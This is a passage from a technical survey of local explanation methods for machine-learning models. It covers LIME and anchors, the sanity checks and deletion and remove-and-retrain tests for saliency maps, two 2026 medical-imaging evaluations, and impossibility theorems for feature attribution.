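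That analysis used a slightly different measure of distance from LIME's default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed the default version and again found that, when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's weights. For models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do, it found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading. The link to gradients is even closer for photographs. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

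### One family of methods

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME and several gradient methods, all fit a linear model to the original model around one input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match the linear model to the original model's outputs or to its gradients.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
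| plain gradient | a vanishingly small amount of random noise added | slopes |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | random noise added | slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | random noise added | outputs |
| gradient times input | the whole input scaled down very slightly | slopes |
| integrated gradients | the whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
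| LIME | random features switched off, with nearer copies counting more | outputs |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression | random features switched off, with weights from the Shapley formula | outputs |
| occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | outputs |

Grad-CAM does not belong to this family.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem about d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the original model is far from linear, d is large, so it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

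To illustrate the theorem, Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then altered the features each method had ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added.

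Han and colleagues recommend methods that can recover the original model when it is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the methods that add noise return the weights, while the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is a good reason to prefer the methods that add noise for predicting the effect of a small change, but the product is a better measure of how much a feature's actual value contributed.

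### Rules instead of weights

LIME's coefficients don't show how far from the original input they still apply. The word "not" may count towards a positive label in "This movie is not bad", but a reader who expects the same in "not good" will be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors avoid this problem because each anchor is a rule with explicit conditions for when it applies. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the classifier predicts a positive label when both "not" and "bad" are present.

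A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that keep the original label, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. The search starts from an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and tries adding each possible condition. It estimates the precision of each candidate by querying the model, and uses most of its queries to distinguish the best candidates from those that score almost as well. It then extends the ten best and repeats the process. A rule qualifies when the estimates show with enough statistical confidence that its precision is above a threshold, usually 0.95, and the search returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

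Suppose each of the toy's features is on in half of the altered photographs. "Ears are on" and "fur is on" each have a precision of 0.5, no better than the empty rule. "Snow is on" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, so the search stops there. Anchors also distinguish A from B, since only A needs both inputs in the rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with anchors using simulated users, who predicted a model's outputs on new cases from an explanation of one case. Users who applied LIME's linear model to every new case were right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the data and the model. Users who applied an anchor only to the cases it covered were right 93% to 99.7% of the time, but each anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases on average. Even a precise anchor may reveal little about a complex model as a whole. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*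 (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit for several kinds of explanation.

Near a decision boundary, anchors can become too long to be useful. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be better in such cases, although users may still apply its explanations too widely.

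### Is a second model an explanation of the first?

A surrogate computes its outputs differently from the network, and its outputs sometimes differ from the network's. Some critics conclude that it is a second model, not an explanation of the first. According to *SIDEs* (2024), Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the objection as a dilemma in which a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simpler one would have to be partly false.

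The usual reply is that scientific models have the same problem and are still useful. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* compares LIME to an idealised scientific model, which can provide a great deal of understanding even though it misrepresents its subject in some respects. *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that LIME's linear model leaves out causally unimportant features and highlights the patterns that matter. Other critics had complained that surrogates resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations, but *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) treats this resemblance as a merit.

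But some idealisations are bad. *SIDEs* contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. They later dropped this assumption because it overstated how much of the pollution came from farms.

A plausible lesson is that a simplification must not distort what people are asking about. Leaving fur out of the toy's explanation is harmless, but treating the inputs of A as separate contributions of 0.5 misleads someone who wants to know what would happen without one of them, because the output would fall by 1, not 0.5. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* likewise accepts simplified explanations only when people have checked them and know where they depart from the model.

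A more direct reply is that each coefficient in the worked examples is a difference between two averages of the original model's outputs. "Across these altered photographs, wolf's lead over husky was on average 2 points higher with the snow than without it" is a true statement about the classifier. The corresponding statement about A is also true, even though the linear model fits A badly. The objection does apply to people who use the surrogate to predict individual outputs without checking its error, but it doesn't show that the coefficients misdescribe the classifier.

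Neither reply shows that a surrogate describes how the world works. As *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues, a faithful explanation shows a scientist what the model relies on, but not whether the phenomenon works that way.

### Different answers from the same method

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input with different random seeds can produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Taking more samples reduces this variation, because Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, although the values they converge to still depend on the kernel width.

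LIME can need many samples, especially for narrow neighbourhoods. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number of samples that is enough to guarantee stable coefficients. This number grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature, and it contains the factor exp(4/σ²), which is about 55 at a width of 1 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at a width of 0.25. Practical problems probably need far fewer samples. But with the weights used above, a copy with one feature switched off has a weight of only about 0.0000001 at a width of 0.25. Nearly all the weight then falls on copies with nothing switched off, which carry no information about what any feature does. LIME is least stable in the narrow neighbourhoods that distinguish A from B.

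Artificial samples are also risky because the model may treat them differently from real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) describes a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues that a biased model can look harmless when probed with LIME or SHAP. An auditor therefore can't clear a model of bias from these explanations alone.

### Sampling at the boundary

If the input is far from the decision boundary, most samples near it get the same label, so they contain little information about what would change that label. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples points close to the boundary. It adds a little noise to the input to make 150 neighbours, then runs an adversarial attack on each one, which searches for a very small change that alters the label. A second attack starts from the altered point and restores the original label. The two attacks produce a pair of points that lie close together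 on opposite sides of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all 150 pairs.

They tested four versions of ABLE, each using a different attack, on six datasets and three kinds of neural network. They measured fidelity by R². For stability, they added slight noise to the input and compared the five most important features before and after, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. A score of 1 means that the lists were identical. These are the averages:

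| Method | Fidelity | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABLE, many-step gradient attack | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, one-step gradient attack | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE, attack using only queries | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME, a more stable version of LIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |

ABLE improves fidelity by a large margin. In the most extreme case, on a network that classified types of forest cover, LIME scored 0.026 and ABLE scored 0.972. ABLE scored lower than an older method in only two of the 18 combinations. It improves stability much less, and the version that used only queries was slightly less stable than GLIME.

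The fidelity scores are not a fair comparison, though, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Enlarging ABLE's radius fivefold lowered its average fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890, so neighbourhood size may not account for the whole gap. Finding out would require testing both surrogates on the same samples.

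ABLE has an advantage in answering contrastive questions because it finds actual points on the other side of the boundary, which a gradient doesn't supply. For the wolf in the toy example, each pair of points would lie on either side of snow = 0.5. The points may not always make sense to a person, because the experiments encoded categories such as occupation as numbers, and an attack can stop at a value between two categories. Three of the four versions also use the network's gradients to find the boundary, so unlike LIME, they need access to the inside of the model.

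## How can one test whether a map is true to the model?

One can check a local surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's. A gradient map makes no predictions, so one can't check it this way, and at first researchers often judged maps by how they looked.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's appearance is poor evidence that it is true to the model. ("Saliency map" is the usual name for a heatmap of influential pixels.) They applied both gradient methods and an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, to the same photographs. An edge detector has no training and never uses the classifier, yet its pictures closely resembled several of the maps. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird" even if the classifier had no part in producing it. Given a photograph of a husky in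 snow, an edge detector would outline the dog, and a developer who mistook that outline for an explanation might wrongly conclude that the badly trained wolf classifier relied on the animal.

### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that a map should pass before anyone relies on it. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. This network was more than 95% accurate on its training images but no better than chance on new ones. If a map stays the same after either change, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

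The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. This method is a variant of the plain gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

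For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the maps' values. When they ignored the signs, the maps ranked the pixels in a similar order before and after randomisation, and a bird in one photograph stayed recognisable through several stages. With the signs kept, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

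This happens because both methods multiply something computed from the derivative by the pixel's own value, or by its difference from the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible in the map even if the derivatives are pure noise.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients with and without this multiplier. On images, only the version without it responded properly to randomised weights, but on a text classifier both versions did. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over the list lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains. Without the multiplier, however,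 the attributions no longer add up to the change in the output.

### Can a good map fail, or a bad one pass?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test photographs contain one centred object. The right map for a trained network may then look like the map for one with random weights, because there is little else to highlight. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect which pictures of digits had lost their bottom half. In another, it saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

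Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones, and when there were two objects, the maps highlighted the one that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example pictures, not measurements, but the examples show that failing on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model.

Passing can be too easy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are, which Adebayo and colleagues had used among others. One of its factors is

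(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that produced fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise.

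Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when a network's top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't either. In a ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry signals past each layer, the logits before and after randomising a layer were often strongly correlated. When they tested maps by covering up image regions instead of randomising layers, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

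### Deletion and insertion

Covering up regions is a more direct test, because it measures how the highlighted pixels affect the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two widely used scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. If the map is right, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates a good map. Deletion roughly tests whether the highlighted pixels were necessary for the prediction, and insertion whether they were sufficient.

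In the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), removing snow, then ears, then fur lowers the wolf probability from 0.72 to 0.24, 0.21 and 0.21, which gives an area of 0.31. Removing fur, then ears, then snow gives 0.72, 0.71 and 0.21, and an area of 0.63. The map (2, 0, 7), which came from adding 5f − 3s to every logit, ranks the features in this second order, so its larger area in the deletion test shows that it is a bad map.

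But the deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the features. The map of the original wolf logit, (2, 3, 2), also ranks snow first, and it scores 0.31 or 0.32 depending on whether ears or fur is deleted next. A contrastive map scores almost the same, although (2, 3, 2) gives credit to fur, which doesn't affect the label.

Removing a pixel also means replacing it with something. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the network may mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they began insertion with a blurred copy of the photograph. For deletion they used a constant colour, because networks can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but the score then depends partly on how the network responds to the filler.

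A method can also score well because it resembles the test. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, made maps by covering random parts of a photograph and crediting the covered pixels with the change in the network's output. On a ResNet-101, these maps scored 0.088 for deletion and 0.844 for insertion, compared with 0.174 and 0.687 for Grad-CAM. Most of the maps looked like scattered blotches, and the researchers conclude that the scores are unreliable without human judgement. This conflates plausibility with faithfulness. An unreadable map fails as an explanation for people, but it may still be faithful to the network.

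### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the filler can lower a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, but the original network had not been trained on such pictures.

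Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), allows for this:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other percentages.

The faster accuracy falls as the percentage of pixels removed rises, the better the method. On three collections of photographs, with five networks for each setting, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random, and often worse. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

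These results are less damning than they looked, because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the old network used. Suppose a map correctly shows that the wolf classifier relies on snow. A new network trained without the snow might learn to tell the animals apart by their faces and stay accurate, and the map would then score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can delay the fall in accuracy, and they remove pixels in stages partly to detect this.

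### The shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the test is also flawed because the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. In the wolf photographs, for example, a large blank patch at the bottom would do so. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks not on the photographs but on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a method had selected. Accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full photographs.

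Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Changing the filler changed how the methods ranked. A good method should do well whether one removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. The two orders produced unrelated rankings of eight methods with a fixed colour (a correlation of −0.01), but the correlation was 0.61 with the new filler. In the test that removes the most important pixels first, the new filler also moved the version of integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies from worst to best of four. Rankings with and without retraining became so similar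 that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses information about a model. With 30% of each picture removed, a retrained network was 72.7% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 43.8% accurate when they formed a random rectangle. ROAR therefore favours maps whose highlighted pixels form blobs, and scattered random pixels are too easy a baseline for such maps.

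They then blurred finished maps, or spread out their brightest points. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Each improved the average ROAR score in at least 74 of 81 comparisons, and the average ROAD score in at least 76. A blurred map's better score therefore isn't evidence that it contains more information about the model, though it might still be a better guide to the important regions than a noisy map.

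This bias may explain some of the earlier successes. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the unsuccessful methods removed scattered pixels. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did well on ROAR, whereas removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients caused no loss of accuracy. The paper suggests that smoothness may have given Grad-CAM its slight edge over the proposed method, and smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap.

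### A test with a known answer

All these tests are run without knowledge of which pixels a network really uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, began with a variant of ROAR. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, the difference was negative whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. For a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive.

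They then built a dataset, BlockMNIST, for which they knew what a correct map should show. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction, so a correct map should highlight only the digit.

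| Training | Position of the digit | What the plain gradient highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | top or bottom | digit and pattern |
| ordinary | always at the top | digit |
| robust | top or bottom | digit |

The second row points to the cause. When the digit can appear in either place, the gradient also highlights the place where it appears in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They proved that it can occur with a simplified version of the data and a very wide network with one hidden layer. In that setting, one optimal classifier has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal could have been, and zero in blocks that never contain it.

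A model that adds five numbers, only one of which is nonzero in any given input, shows the same effect. The derivative is 1 for all five, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity because raising any of them would raise the total. But it is wrong about four of the five if read as an explanation of why this input got its total. Gradient times input would credit only the nonzero number, though it would work less neatly on BlockMNIST, where the pattern isn't blank.

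The robust networks in the table had gone through adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for the small alteration of each training image that most increases the loss L, and trains the network on the altered image. Shah and colleagues leave open how this reduces leakage, but a first-order estimate makes the result unsurprising. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the loss can rise by about

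ε × Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

so adversarial training penalises sensitivity to every pixel. Sensitivity to the digit is worth the penalty because the network needs it to be accurate, whereas sensitivity to the pattern brings no benefit. On all four sets of real images, robust networks also did better than ordinary ones, and stronger adversarial training widened the lead. None of this rescues the gradient map of an ordinary network, because robust training produces a different classifier with a different map.

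### Breast imaging in 2026

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They applied deletion to 116 test scans, removing patches in four ways. Three methods replaced the patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's calculation, so it needed no replacement values.

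The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. The two methods below it combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how information passes between patches.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
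| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |

With black patches, no method differs clearly from a random order, probably because black patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, all four methods easily beat a random order. The filler can therefore determine whether a map looks faithful at all. This result is firmer than the one Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, that the ranking of the methods depends on the filler, because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap in every column.

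On insertion with attention masking, Grad-CAM (0.637), Gradient Attention Rollout (0.621) and HiResCAM (0.583) were clearly better than a random order (0.505), but Grad-SAM (0.525) was not. In an example malignant scan, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, so a doctor could not have told the better methods from the worse ones by looking.

Part of the leading methods' advantage came from using the predicted class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. They also replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients when averaging, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the study covers one task and one architecture.

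The second study, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), audited mammography classifiers to test whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. It used 1,345 mammograms with cancer and 15 classifiers of three architectures. It compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

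Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others. A second measure was the ratio of the map's average value inside the lesion to its average in the rest of the breast, expressed in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. All three methods also did worse in dense breasts on this measure. The gap could come from the image, the classifier or the method, and Jaheen used several controls to separate these possible causes.

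One control was a map that uses no classifier. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which marks small spots that stand out. The other control used the same networks with random weights.

| Method | Gap between dense and other breasts | Excess over the classifier-free map's gap | Excess over the random networks' gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 bits | 0.42 | 0.84 |
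| integrated gradients | 0.62 bits | 0.18 | 0.67 (one architecture) |
| occlusion | 1.27 bits | 0.83 | not tested |

The classifier-free map had a gap of 0.44 bits, so cancers in dense breasts stand out less even without a classifier. After correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's gap exceeded this one by a statistically significant amount. Both methods' gaps were significantly larger than those for the random networks, so the gaps depend on what the networks had learned.

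All three methods also did well on a ROAD test. In 94% to 99% of mammograms, removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted first. But a map only slightly better than random can pass this test, and Jaheen doesn't report how the classifier-free map does on it.

Jaheen then filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the effect of filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so a faithful map should highlight it less there. A map that misses the cancer may therefore reflect a fault in the classifier. Differences between the patients also explained much of the gap. Cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, on which the maps did worse. After adjusting for such differences, only occlusion still had a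 significant gap in the main analysis, and a more flexible adjustment left no significant gap for any method.

### What a pass is worth

Here is how the best-known gradient maps have done.

| Map | Randomised weights | ROAR | 2026 breast imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain gradient | pass | no better than random | not tested |
| integrated gradients | on images, pass only if one keeps the signs or drops the multiplier | no better than random | passed ROAD in nearly all mammograms |
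| Grad-CAM | pass | did well on CIFAR-10 | passed ROAD in nearly all mammograms; beat a random order on MRI except with black patches |
| guided backpropagation | fail on ordinary photographs, pass on purpose-built tasks | no better than random | not tested |

Grad-CAM has the best record, although its smooth maps have an advantage in removal tests. Even a method that passed every test might not be faithful to the model. The randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The toy map (2, 0, 7) would pass because it depends on the weights, yet it gives no credit to snow. Deletion detects that error but not the credit that (2, 3, 2) gives to fur. The plain gradient passed the randomisation test but highlighted an irrelevant pattern in BlockMNIST.

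Most published scores are also averages over many images, while a local explanation concerns one. A method that is right about most mammograms can therefore be wrong about a given one. Someone who has to rely on a particular map can run the deletion test on that image with more than one filler, and compare the results with those from deleting random patches of the same size and shape.

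## How much can an explanation at one input reveal about the model?

An explanation can be faithful but useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the prediction, which can't be wrong but teaches the user nothing. The sixth of the seven criteria therefore requires an explanation to narrow down how the model behaves on other inputs. A user who reads that snow contributed 3 points to the wolf score will probably conclude that less snow would have lowered the score. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the method that produced the number and on what the user already knows about the model.

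### What the attribution axioms secure

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution method should have:

- **Completeness.** As before, this means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this gives the size and sign of each number a meaning. It matters most when people use the score itself, as when a model sets an insurance premium.
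- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero. The plain gradient fails the first part wherever the function has gone flat.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that this is useful when several models vote.
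- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.

Completeness implies the first part of sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule both satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms don't single out one method.

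Implementation invariance also doesn't prevent the shift described earlier from changing logit maps, because the two networks have different logits and the axiom therefore doesn't require their maps to match.

The axioms are about dividing a total into shares. They don't require that the shares let anyone predict what the model would do if the input changed.

### Two demands that one map cannot meet

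Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a single linear function in each, so weak dependence requires the map to be the same for every input in a region. The plain gradient has this property. Their version of completeness is looser than the axiom, and requires only that one can compute the output from the map and the input.

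The conflict already appears in a linear model with D features:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b

The model has D weights and a constant, but a map holds only D numbers. For example, 2x and 2x + 1 both have a slope of 2, so the slope doesn't show whether the output at x = 1 is 2 or 3. A map could report the output itself, but the output changes with x. Interleaving the digits of two numbers would fit both into one, but the map would be unreadable. Measuring the change in output from a baseline cancels the constant if the baseline is in the same region as the input. If the baseline is in another region, with its own constant, the two constants don't cancel.

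Integrated gradients is complete, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1.

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

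At all three inputs, raising x₁ slightly has three times the effect of raising x₂ by the same amount. But integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at the first input, ties the two at the second, and ranks x₁ first at the third. The attributions are a valid account of where the 6, 8 or 16 points came from, because part of each total built up below 1, where x₂ counted for more. They are a poor guide to how a small change to the current input would affect the output.

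Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give credit to the network's constants as well as its inputs. For a ReLU network with constants b, called biases,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

This "full gradient" satisfies both demands. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it attributes the whole output to the outer constant and none to x, which is fair because the function doesn't respond to x near that point. But a deep network has many biases, and telling a doctor that one of them was responsible won't explain much. To make a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into one number per pixel, and by their theorem that picture can't satisfy both demands.

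### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether increasing a particular feature would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier responds to a watermark on its X-rays. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such questions as hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as the feature increases within some distance δ of its current value, and the alternative that it falls. The user decides from the attributions alone whether to reject the null hypothesis.

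Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.) Both are for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, and every way of reading its output,

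specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

So using the attributions isn't guaranteed to be better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the interval around the input, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that interval with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition.

The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature that ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is −1, and the user cares about values between −0.2 and 0.2. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal f(0) − f(−1). The first model is a straight line that rises from −1 at the baseline through 0 at the input. The second also starts at −1, but climbs more steeply to 0.2 at x = −0.2, then falls through 0 at the input. The feature gets an attribution of 1 in both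 models, but increasing it from 0 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

Conversely, the attribution can change when nothing near the input does. If we bend the left end of the first line so that it starts at +1, but leave the line unchanged between −0.2 and 0.2, the attribution changes from 1 to −1.

When there are many features, it is enough to consider models that use only one, because linearity then gives that feature the same attribution as in the one-feature case. For SHAP, whose baseline is a distribution, one bends the curve at points away from the input until the curve's average over that distribution has the required value.

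A positive attribution doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Those values don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right.

The failures also occur in simple, uncontrived families of functions, such as f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time.

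The plain gradient does better on this question, since it gives the right direction for a small enough change. How small depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't show it. (The published proposition uses one size of change for all models, which can't be right for a rich class, since a function can be flat at the input and steep just beside it.)

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one tries random values of it within the range and checks whether the output ever moves by more than some amount ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, their formula for the sensitivity after n queries is

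1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

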